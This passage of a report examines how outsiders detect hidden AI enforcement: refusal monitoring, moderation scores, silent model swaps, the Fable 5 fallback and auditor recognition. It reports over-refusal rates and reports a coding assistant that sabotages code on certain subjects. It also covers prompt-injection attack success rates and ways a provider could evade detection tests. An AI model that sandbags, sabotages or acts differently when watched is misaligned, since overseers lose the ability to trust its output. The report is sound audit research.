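Repeating the tests also showed that a single run can be misleading. In 27 percent of the audit's test conditions, the product provided the harmful content in some repeats but not in others. Some of this variation came from the simulated users, who worded their messages differently each time.

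The two studies' findings on Gemini can both be right because the studies measured different things. An app could add more warnings to its answers on religion and still comply more often when a user persists. Anyone claiming that apps are "stricter" needs to specify whether the apps hedge more, refuse more or provide less information.

Other comparisons also found differences between the API and the app without a consistent direction, so testers have to test the app itself to know how it behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as encouraging a delusion, over the API as in the app. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly models endorsed a pseudoscientific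 claim. GPT-4.1 scored 35 over the API and 13 in the app, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 15 over the API and 36 in the app.

### Refusals that change over time

A provider can change a rule without announcing it, so a one-time test soon goes out of date. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a public monitoring system, to catch such changes. It covers 421 topics and about 3,100 Wikipedia articles. In the summer of 2025, it prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the articles roughly every two weeks. It also sent the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the free scoring tool, every week.

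Wikipedia articles can test for excessive caution, because a chatbot should seldom have a reason to refuse them. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of them and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. DeepSeek refused about 2.5 percent overall, but 31 percent of articles on subjects sensitive in China.

The researchers also found two changes in refusal rates that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon afterward.

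These large percentages come from small counts. Each topic had at most about ten articles, so the rise on Israel amounts to around four more refused articles, and GPT-5's rise on abortion to two. The August 18 round for GPT-4.1 also covered only 2,650 of the usual 3,774 entries (some articles belong to several topics). The researchers don't report repeating the Israel prompts to see how much the result varied.

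They did repeat four prompts 100 times each with GPT-4.1, to check the shift on abortion:

| Article | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | 0 |

The control rules out a general fault, and the refusals of "Abortion" were clearly not accidental. In the 12 runs where the model didn't openly refuse that prompt, it still failed to repeat the article. But nobody had run these prompts 100 times before the shift. "Anti-abortion movements" had not previously produced a refusal, but the model also didn't refuse it in 25 of the 100 later runs, so a single earlier run without a refusal might have been luck. The same luck would have been less likely for "Abortion". The researchers reasonably conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased.

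The cause of the shift is much less certain. The researchers note that Texas passed a bill against abortion pills on September 3, and that news coverage of Israel and Gaza was heavy in late August. But with dozens of categories and constant news, some shift will usually coincide with a relevant event, and an update made for another reason could have had the same effect. The refusals alone can't establish the cause, though OpenAI's records could.

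Repeating every prompt would give much better evidence, but it would be expensive. One round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly monitoring of the OpenAI and DeepSeek models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that adding repeats could easily multiply this by a hundred. A cheaper method, which they used for the topic of abortion, is to run a wide range of prompts once each and repeat only those whose responses seem to have changed.

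### Comparing public scores with behavior

If a provider offers a public scoring tool, a tester can send it the same texts as the product and compare the results.

| | Product answers | Product refuses or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the text | The provider may score this content without acting on it | The score may explain the action |
| Tool doesn't flag the text | Nothing to explain | Another rule, another classifier or the model's training is at work |

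In AI Watchman's totals for the start of September 2025, the moderation endpoint flagged 90 of the 3,774 entries, while GPT-5 refused 44. GPT-5 therefore did not refuse at least 46 of the entries that the endpoint flagged. Developers decide whether to act on the endpoint's flags, so this gap is not a sign of neglect.

GPT-4.1 refused 194 entries in the same period, so the endpoint must have left at least 104 of them unflagged. But excluding the 70 percent of refusals where the stated reason was length leaves only about 59, and the endpoint could in principle have flagged all of those. The articles' subjects are more informative, because GPT-4.1 most often refused articles about American politicians, and none of the endpoint's 13 categories covers politicians as such.

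Outsiders can also compare changes over time. The endpoint's flagging rate stayed at about 2.4 percent all summer, while GPT-4.1's refusals rose from 3.6 to 5.1 percent in the last two weeks of August. The endpoint's flags didn't increase for articles on Israel either. A change in the public endpoint therefore didn't cause the rise in refusals.

GPT-5's error message about limited access is the clearest example of a block that no public score could explain. The message mentions safety and links to an OpenAI post on the risks of AI in biology, but OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no category for biology. OpenAI's API documentation did not list the error at the time, so it was easier to find the published rule than to learn how OpenAI would enforce it.

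The comparison fails if the product uses a different classifier from the public tool. Suppose ChatGPT's internal classifier gives a message 0.9 and blocks it, while the public tool gives the same message 0.2. A tester would report that no score explains the block, even though the internal score caused it. If the scores were swapped, the provider would seem to have ignored a high score that its own system never produced.

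This problem arises with ChatGPT, which uses what OpenAI calls an internal version of its moderation tool. It also arises with Meta and Google. Both have released safety classifiers for developers, but Steel and colleagues found that neither discloses whether it uses them in its own chatbot.

Dai and colleagues built an "emulated ChatGPT" that counts a text as blocked if either the moderation endpoint flags it or the GPT model refuses it. The endpoint flagged a passage about Joe Biden's family because it described a fatal car accident, so the emulation would count that passage as blocked. The researchers didn't test whether the real app would withhold it, and users would probably complain if the app blocked every mention of a fatal accident.

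A tester can partly check whether the public tool resembles the hidden one by sending the product many texts across the full range of public scores. If the product rarely blocks texts that score below 0.6 and often blocks those that score above it, the two systems are probably related. If the blocks are unrelated to the public scores, the tester can still report the blocks, but can't say whether the provider ignores its own scores.

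### Location, language and local copies

Providers could also apply different rules in different countries. The largest study of this is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. For models that run on a provider's servers, they used virtual private networks to make requests appear to come from up to 12 countries.

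The study distinguished hard moderation, a complete refusal, from soft moderation, such as an evasive or incomplete answer. Soft moderation was more common in every category, but the study defined it broadly. When a user called gay people a burden on society and Gemini disagreed, the reply counted as soft moderation, though many people would call it an answer.

The measured rate again depended heavily on the judge. The study's own classifier found soft moderation in 54 percent of answers, while Gemini and ChatGPT found it in about 16 percent. A manual check of over 12,000 classifications agreed with the classifier on 91 percent. But the check used the same broad definition, so it can't show whether the definition is right.

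Requests that appeared to come from Russia were moderated most often, at 33.0 percent compared with an average of 29.8 percent. This may reflect which models were available there more than Russian rules. The OpenAI and Gemini models weren't available in Russia, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest moderation rate of any model in the study. Leaving GPT-4.1 out would tend to raise Russia's average even if every other model treated Russian and American users the same way.

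Comparing a single model across countries avoids that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements on German politics over 50 percent of the time when queried from India, about 35 percent from Germany and 29 percent from Brazil. These large gaps are the study's best evidence that location matters. But the researchers didn't repeat the queries. For each group of statements, they used a fixed set of ten and added up to ten more at random, so differences in the statements could explain part of the gap.

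Moderation rates also varied by language, from 22 percent for Portuguese to 34 percent for Zulu. The researchers suggest that the models had seen little Zulu in training and became overcautious. If so, Zulu speakers would be at a disadvantage even though nobody wrote a rule against them. Machine translation may also have changed the tone of some statements, although native speakers checked the translations.

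The researchers could separate the effects of training from those of the provider's service only for DeepSeek V3, because they ran its released weights on their own servers as well as using DeepSeek's API. The paper's abstract and conclusion report more moderation in the local copy, but its detailed results show the opposite, with a soft moderation rate of 26.8 percent online and 23.2 percent locally. The detailed figures are more believable because the results for statements about religion in China also show more moderation online (41 percent) than locally (about 24 percent).

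Much of DeepSeek's caution evidently comes from training, since a local copy has no provider to filter its answers. The online version is moderated more, which suggests that the company's service adds some restrictions, though different default settings could also contribute. Dai and colleagues found more direct evidence of a separate filter. DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the fixed error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. When they wrote to it in Chinese, its refusals usually took this form, without an apology or explanation.

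## How outsiders detect a silent change of model or weaker answers

A tester can recognize a refusal or an error message from a single reply, but an answer from a cheaper model, or from one the provider has deliberately weakened, looks like any other answer. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of coding problems of a certain kind and its replacement solves 70 percent. The replacement is only 1.5 times as likely to give a wrong answer, so one wrong answer is very weak evidence of a switch. To detect the switch, the tester has to collect many answers and compare their distribution (how often each possible answer comes up) with that of a model known to be genuine.

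Much of the research on this problem concerns companies that rent out other developers' models and could save money by secretly running a cheaper version. Such a swap isn't enforcement, because the company isn't applying a rule about how people use the model, but a tester can use the same statistical methods to look for hidden enforcement.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of answers:

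MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and E means the average over many pairs of answers to the same prompt. The function k measures how similar two answers are. The researchers got the best results by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the API runs the genuine model, answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the MMD is close to zero.

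For example, suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time and the API does so 70 percent of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with a probability of 0.82, two from the API with 0.58, and one from each with 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

Some difference will arise by chance even if the models are identical. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of these random splits produce an MMD as large as the original, the tester concludes that the distributions are different.

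In their simulations, Gao and colleagues prompted models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of 10 continuations per passage, or 250 from each source. They tried the test on watermarked models, which hide a statistical pattern in their text, and on quantized ones, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. The median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent, but power was much lower against the mildest quantization. The test always detected a swap to an entirely different model, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three times in four.

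The test could also detect fine-tuning (extra training on new examples). After the researchers trained a Llama model on computer code for just 42 steps, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. So unrelated prompts can be enough to detect a permanent change to a model. The test would miss a safeguard that switches on only for certain requests, as in the original version of Fable 5, because the Wikipedia prompts would still go to the unaltered model.

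### Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered one or more of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run their own trusted copies for comparison. They used a significance level of 0.01, and each test cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from the trusted copies. Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock had the most flagged endpoints, and Perplexity failed every test.

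Only two of the nine companies, Fireworks and Together, had disclosed a change that would alter the model's output. Fireworks had one of the 11 flagged endpoints and Together had none, so the other ten belonged to companies that had disclosed no such change. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and says the team didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

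This test can flag a difference, but it doesn't show what the company changed. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the trusted copy's. In one example, all three of its continuations gave a book the same publisher and year, while the trusted copy made up different ones. A cheaper model could cause this, but so could a lower temperature setting. Still, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

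A flag also doesn't prove that the answers were worse. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two versions explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Users who pay for a particular model have reason to object to any undisclosed change, but they also need evidence about quality to claim that the model got worse. The findings are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how these companies run their models now.

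### Where these tests fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to defeat the available tests. Their most effective trick was to send only some requests to the substitute. If a share s of the API's answers comes from the substitute, the MMD falls to s² times its full value:

MMD(original, mixture) = s² × MMD(original, substitute)

At 20 percent substitution, only 4 percent of the original signal remains. In the experiment, the MMD test flagged this mixture about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider by chance.

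Cai and colleagues found that, even without mixing, the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. The earlier paper reported 77.4 percent with similar prompts, but that figure is a median over several models and kinds of change, so the test could still do badly on some combinations.

Other methods that rely on text had similar trouble:

- **Recognizing a model's style.** Trained classifiers can tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time, according to earlier research. When Cai and colleagues asked them to distinguish a model from its quantized version, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.
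- **Asking the model what it is.** Models usually named their family and developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made them misidentify themselves.
- **Running a benchmark.** On a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its quantized version scored 77.8. A provider could also recognize questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the genuine model.

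Honest providers can also fail a test that compares their answers with those of a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues set several APIs and their own copies of two models to always choose the most likely token, which should in theory produce identical answers. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and rounding errors on the chips. A tester who treated every mismatch as fraud would therefore accuse honest providers too.

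A better signal is the probability the model gave each token, which some APIs return with the text. These probabilities are very sensitive to changes in the model's weights. But the tester still needs the genuine model for comparison, and the provider can stop returning the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic's returned none.

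Newer tests are designed to get more information from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the API's answer ranks among them according to the copy's own probabilities. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR*'s own method is for cases where the provider and tester share the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The tester can then check whether the genuine model would have made nearly the same choices, instead of comparing averages. This requires the model's weights and the provider's cooperation.

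Researchers also examine more than the wording of answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an AI agent picks, such as a web search or a calculator, when it has several options. Its statistic works like the "yes" and "no" example above, with tools in place of words. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) looks for cases where the right model answers but uses less reasoning than the customer requested.

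Relays, which resell access to other companies' models, have attracted particular attention. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests that a relay sends to a substitute model. If the relay mixes models, this estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. The paper covers 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT.

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run a trusted copy of their closed models. A tester can compare a relay with the official API, or the official API today with the same API last month. Neither comparison would reveal a rule that the developer has applied since launch, because the baseline answers would already reflect that rule.

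### Finding a rule that affects 0.03 percent of traffic

Take a rule that affects 0.03 percent of traffic, which was Anthropic's estimate for its original hidden limits on Fable 5. If a rule affects a share f of requests, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, the sample has to contain

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

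requests. With f = 0.0003, that is about 10,000. An outsider can't draw such a sample, since other people's requests are private, and a tester's own prompts may not resemble them at all.

Having one weakened answer among 10,000 wouldn't help much anyway, because the tester wouldn't know which one it was. They would have to notice that the tested model fails slightly more often than an unaffected one. For failure rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

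n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level of 0.05. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 20 percent for the unaffected model. The other figures are invented, except for the 0.03 percent.

| Prompts | Answers the rule affects | Failure rate of affected answers | Overall failure rate | Answers needed from each model |
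|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03% | 100% | 20.024% | About 44 million |
| Aimed at the suspected subject | 50% | 100% | 60% | About 20 |
| Aimed at the suspected subject | 50% | 40% | 30% | About 290 |

Random prompts are very unlikely to reveal a rule that weakens answers on only a few subjects, even if it ruins every answer it affects. A tester who knows the subjects has a much easier job, and a graduate student could run the test in an afternoon. Anthropic's system card named training pipelines and chip design, so a tester could have started there. If the rule is unpublished, the tester has to guess the subject, and finding nothing may only mean they guessed wrong.

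The tester also needs tasks with measurable results, because a vague answer about strategy would be much harder to grade. To test the Fable 5 limits, the tester could ask for code that trains a small language model, then time the code and check how well the trained model works.

When testers have no model known to be unaffected to compare against, the best substitute is usually a task on a neighboring subject. For example, they could give the model two equally difficult programming tasks, one about training a language model and the other about training a weather model. If quality falls only on the first task after an update, a general decline is unlikely to be the cause. But a provider's classifier might also flag the weather task, which would hide part of the effect.

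The same approach works for a developer who suspects that a coding assistant has deliberately damaged a program. The developer can't tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake by looking at a single bad edit, however suspicious. They could restore the original code and repeat the request 20 times, then do the same with a copy in which only the names and comments have been changed to suggest a different subject. If the assistant breaks the first version far more often, the subject probably affects how it edits the code. The model could still have picked up this behavior in training, without anyone at the company having written a rule.

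### Fable 5's apparent decline in July 2026

According to Paddo, a benchmark group called BridgeBench traced users' complaints about the restored Fable 5 to fallback rather than changed weights. The company Mercor tested Fable 5 for the June launch and again after its return. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports the first results, and *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports the second. The scores are the share of tasks the model solved on a single attempt.

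| Test | June | After the return | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, all software tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Diagnosing and debugging systems | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Users were right that something had changed. The overall drop was 10.7 points, and the June score had a margin of error of 6.2 points. If that is a 95 percent margin and the later score had a similar one, a difference of more than about 9 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

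Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The results fit this explanation, since nearly all the loss was in debugging, where a request can look like a search for security flaws. If Anthropic had swapped in a generally weaker model, the other scores would probably have fallen too.

But Mercor doesn't report how many tasks Opus 4.8 answered, so its explanation is an inference. In June, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about 26 points on the debugging tasks. If the affected tasks were typical, Opus 4.8 would have had to take over about 74 percent of the debugging tasks to lower the score by 19.3 points. If the classifier instead caused tasks to fail, blocking about 28 percent would have been enough. A rate of 74 percent is very high for a classifier aimed at cybersecurity, but switching models halfway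 through a long task might also lower the score further. Logs of the switches would settle whether Mercor's explanation is right.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that in June Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to look for it. This fallback was also optional in the API, so testing firms could publish different scores for the same model without any of them making a mistake.

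Vals AI, one of these firms, published two sets of scores. With fallback answers included, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the model scored 55.56 percent and ranked 94th. On the firm's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a safeguard that greatly changes the results in one of them.

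Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, separated its results by which model did the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed by itself, but only 17.6 percent of those that classifiers flagged and Opus 4.8 took over. The gap overstates the effect of the switch if the flagged tasks were harder than the rest, and understates it if they were easier. Running the flagged tasks on Fable 5 without the classifiers would be a fairer comparison, but outsiders couldn't do that.

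### The same model under different safeguards

Anthropic can make that comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. Any real difference between their scores should come from the safeguards or from how Anthropic ran the test.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1. Paddo calls this 5.1-point gap real because the standard error is only about two points for each model. That is too quick, because the gap between two uncertain scores is more uncertain than either score. Mythos 5.1 made 660 attempts and Fable 5.1 made 990, which gives standard errors of about 1.9 and 1.6 points if the attempts are independent. These fit the range that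 Anthropic reports. The standard error of the gap is then

√(1.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.5 points

The gap is about twice as large, and chance would produce one at least that big about 4 percent of the time, which is barely statistically significant.

Other evidence gives better reasons to believe the gap is real. Both versions attempted the same tasks many times, which makes the comparison on those tasks more precise than this calculation suggests. The earlier pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also shared weights and differed in the same direction on an older version of the test, as a table from R&D World (2026) shows. Anthropic itself, in a launch-page footnote quoted by Paddo, attributes the gap to tasks in which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

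Paddo also claims that the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity, so the whole loss came from false alarms. Anthropic's description only partly supports this. Anthropic says the test emphasizes subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, which doesn't rule out a few tasks with a security element.

The gap gives a rough estimate of how often the safeguards intervened. If every intervention turned an attempt into a failure, and the affected tasks were otherwise typical, the safeguards affected about 8 percent of attempts (5.1 divided by 60.9). If Opus 4.8 completed some of the affected tasks, the safeguards must have affected more attempts than that. Anthropic could replace this estimate with an exact count by publishing the results for each task with a record of the interventions.

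Security tests of the same model show how misleading an unlabeled switch can be. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker that succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, compared with 0.3 percent against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. A customer who saw only these figures would conclude that Fable 5.1 is much easier to trick.

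Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded in 9.77 percent of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. At Opus 4.8's rate, about 36 of those 369 would have succeeded. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87 percent of all attempts, but in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Opus 4.8 handled about 64 percent of the requests in that test, so nearly nine in ten attacks on it must have succeeded.

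This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the classifier decided which requests each model received and may have left the milder ones for Fable 5.1. Fallback also made no clear difference in a broader Gray Swan benchmark, where 23 percent of runs switched models. The success rate was 0.06 percent when the fallback model answered and 0.07 percent when Fable 5.1 did. A tester who wants to know what customers receive should report the combined result, but a claim about the model itself requires separate results for each model.

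### What a response's label and speed can show

API responses usually include the name of the model that wrote the answer. If a customer asked for Fable 5.1 and the label names Opus 4.8, that is good evidence of a switch, because the provider has little reason to invent one. A label naming Fable 5.1 is much weaker evidence that Fable 5.1 answered, because the provider's software writes the label and a dishonest relay can change it. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether the provider weakened the model's answers. Under the original limits on Fable 5, the label could have correctly named Fable 5 on every weakened answer.

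A provider can slow down a small model but can't easily make a large one faster, so a sudden change in speed is a reason to investigate. But speed also depends heavily on the number of other users. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip, it produced 117 tokens per second for one request. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 971 in total, or about 15 per request, which is about an eighth of the speed.

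Timing is even less useful for detecting weakened answers. A provider can weaken an answer with an extra sentence of instructions, a steering vector or a small fine-tuned add-on, and these require so little additional computing that the response time can still be normal.

### Proof from cryptography or hardware

Cryptography could in principle let a provider prove to the user that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights, but generating these proofs takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model, and a chatbot makes a separate prediction for every token. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still considered the computational overhead substantial for large language models.

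Hardware attestation takes much less computation. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. The chip calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one they expect. If the provider has swapped in a quantized model, the hashes don't match.

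Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows responses, using the same Llama model and chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 2.9 percent fewer tokens per second and took 79 milliseconds to start answering instead of 68. With one request, it was about 15 percent slower. Busy commercial services would mostly be closer to the first case, so speed isn't a strong reason to reject attestation. The larger obstacles are that providers have to offer it and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

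Attestation also proves only what the hash covers. If the hash covers just the weights, a classifier outside the protected area can still send a request to another model, though that answer would lack a valid proof. The provider can also add an instruction to the prompt before it reaches the genuine model, and the proof will still be valid. A steering vector can likewise change the answer without changing the stored weights.

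The provider could extend the hash to everything that handles the request, including the classifiers and any added instructions. The user would then know that the software hadn't changed, but not what it does. The attested code could include a rule that weakens answers on certain subjects, and someone would have to read the code to find it. A company that won't publish its code could show it to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Any user could then check that the provider was still running the version the auditor had read.

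## Whether these gaps undermine external audits

An auditor who can read a provider's code can check more than one who can only send prompts, but many audits don't need that much access. The access needed depends on whether the auditor wants to know what the model can do, what users actually receive, or whether the provider follows its stated rules. A gap between what a provider measures, reports and enforces can undermine one of these findings without affecting the others.

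### Which gap spoils which finding

Hidden enforcement most seriously undermines capability audits, which test how much a model could do at its best, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 difficult tasks, and a hidden safeguard weakened its answers on 20 of the 40 it failed. Without the safeguard, it might have completed as many as 80. The score of 60 is therefore a minimum, but anyone judging whether the model is too weak to do serious harm needs a maximum.

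A product audit tests what users receive, including any safeguards. A hidden safeguard makes the result misleading only if it affects the auditor and ordinary users differently. For example, an auditor using new accounts might find that a chatbot fully answers questions about drug doses, while a nurse whose account has several false flags gets vaguer answers to the same questions.

A compliance audit tests whether the provider does what it has promised, so the gaps that undermine it most are flags that lead to no action and rules that nobody enforces. Suppose a provider promises to ban people who threaten violence, and an auditor sends threats from 50 test accounts. If the provider bans 30 of them, the auditor has found 20 apparent failures but can't tell whether the classifier missed those threats, reviewers dismissed them, or they are still waiting in a queue. The provider's transparency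 report won't help if it leaves out dismissed flags.

Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the gap either. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. Regular outside tests of the classifiers might have caught the problem sooner.

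### Could evaluators trust their results for Fable 5?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden limits on help with AI development, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed at a task or a safeguard had made it fail. Running the task again wouldn't show which had happened, since the safeguard would probably react to the same request in the same way.

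How much this matters depends on the share of a test's tasks that a safeguard may have affected. If that share is s and the model completed a share a of the tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from a to a + s. On a broad test with s at 0.03 percent, Anthropic's estimate for all traffic, the difference is negligible. On a test made up entirely of AI development tasks, s could be close to 100 percent, so the score would put almost no upper limit on what the model can do.

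Such tests are common because many evaluators want to know whether AI can speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). METR published this evaluation on September 1, well after Anthropic had dropped the hidden limits, but a classifier meant to detect frontier model development could easily have flagged such a task. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* points out that code for coordinating many chips looks much the same whether someone is training a frontier system or a small model for their own product.

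One reply to Kapoor is that the rule was narrow. This is a good answer for someone testing Fable 5 on medical or legal questions, which the limits were unlikely to affect, but a poor one for someone testing it mainly on AI research.

Anthropic had also described the rule in its system card, so a careful evaluator could have left out the affected subjects or reported those scores as minimums. Either step would have prevented a false conclusion, but the evaluator still could not have fully measured the model's ability in those subjects.

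The most convincing reply is that an audit of the delivered product remains valid because customers received the weakened answers too. When Fable 5 visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, evaluators could either score the delivered product or try to isolate what *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls the "pure" model. With the hidden limits, they could only score the delivered product. Even then, the average score would be misleading if the tests triggered the safeguard much more often than customers' work did.

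Kapoor was therefore right about capability tests on AI development, but the argument doesn't extend to every evaluation of Fable 5. Now that the safeguard is visible, evaluators can tell which tasks it affected, but not how well Fable 5 would have done on them otherwise. To measure that, they need a version of the model without the safeguard.

### When a provider recognizes the auditor

The limits on Fable 5 applied to a type of request, whoever sent it. A provider could instead use one set of rules for ordinary users and a better one for accounts it knows belong to auditors. The auditors would then get the same answers as they would from an honest provider that used the better rules for everyone. If the provider always recognizes auditors, they cannot distinguish the two providers, however many prompts they send.

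In practice, a provider would probably miss some test accounts. If it recognizes each one with probability d, and an unrecognized account exposes the hidden rule with probability q, the chance that at least one of m independent accounts exposes it is

1 − [1 − (1 − d) × q]ᵐ

If d is 90 percent and q is 50 percent, each account has a 5 percent chance of exposing the rule, and an auditor needs 45 accounts for a 90 percent chance overall. This assumes the accounts are independent. If they share a payment card or a network address, the provider may recognize all of them at once, and opening more won't help.

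*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) studies a related deception, in which the provider lies about its reasons. Its example is a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but tells each of them that their shoes are wrong. A customer can't disprove this, because a bouncer with a genuine rule about shoes could have made the same decision and given the same explanation.

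Their proof for software follows the same steps. It assumes the user sees only their own data, the decision and an explanation, and that the provider can choose the explanation. If the provider rejects someone because of a forbidden feature, such as race, it can construct a second rule that also rejects this person but ignores the feature, and present that rule as the reason. A single explanation from a remote model therefore can't show that the provider's real rule is fair.

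Several explanations are more useful than one because a user can check them for contradictions. If a bouncer says he turned a customer away because of his shoes, but admits another customer wearing the same shoes, the shoes can't be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan simulated a user looking for such contradictions in a neural network that assessed German credit applications, and concluded that the chance of finding one is low in practical settings. They suggest that users pool their observations, or that researchers design cryptographic proofs that an explanation is true.

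Dai and colleagues used a similar contradiction to cast doubt on GPT-4.1's stated reasons for refusing. The model writes its own explanations, so it may be that nobody at OpenAI chose those reasons.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues later studied whether auditors can catch a dishonest provider by choosing better questions. In their setup, the auditor wants to estimate a property such as whether two groups get favorable decisions equally often. The provider can choose its answers strategically, as long as the model it uses afterward agrees with them. The researchers proved that if the provider's models can fit any data, no method of choosing questions does better than choosing them at random.

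This is because an auditor can infer a lot about how a rigid model treats other cases from its answers, while a very flexible model can give the auditor good answers and behave differently everywhere else. Large language models are very flexible, so the result is discouraging, although it concerns simple decisions and not open-ended conversation. The result also assumes that users get the same answers as the auditor to the same questions. A provider that recognizes auditors can escape even this constraint by giving ordinary users different answers.

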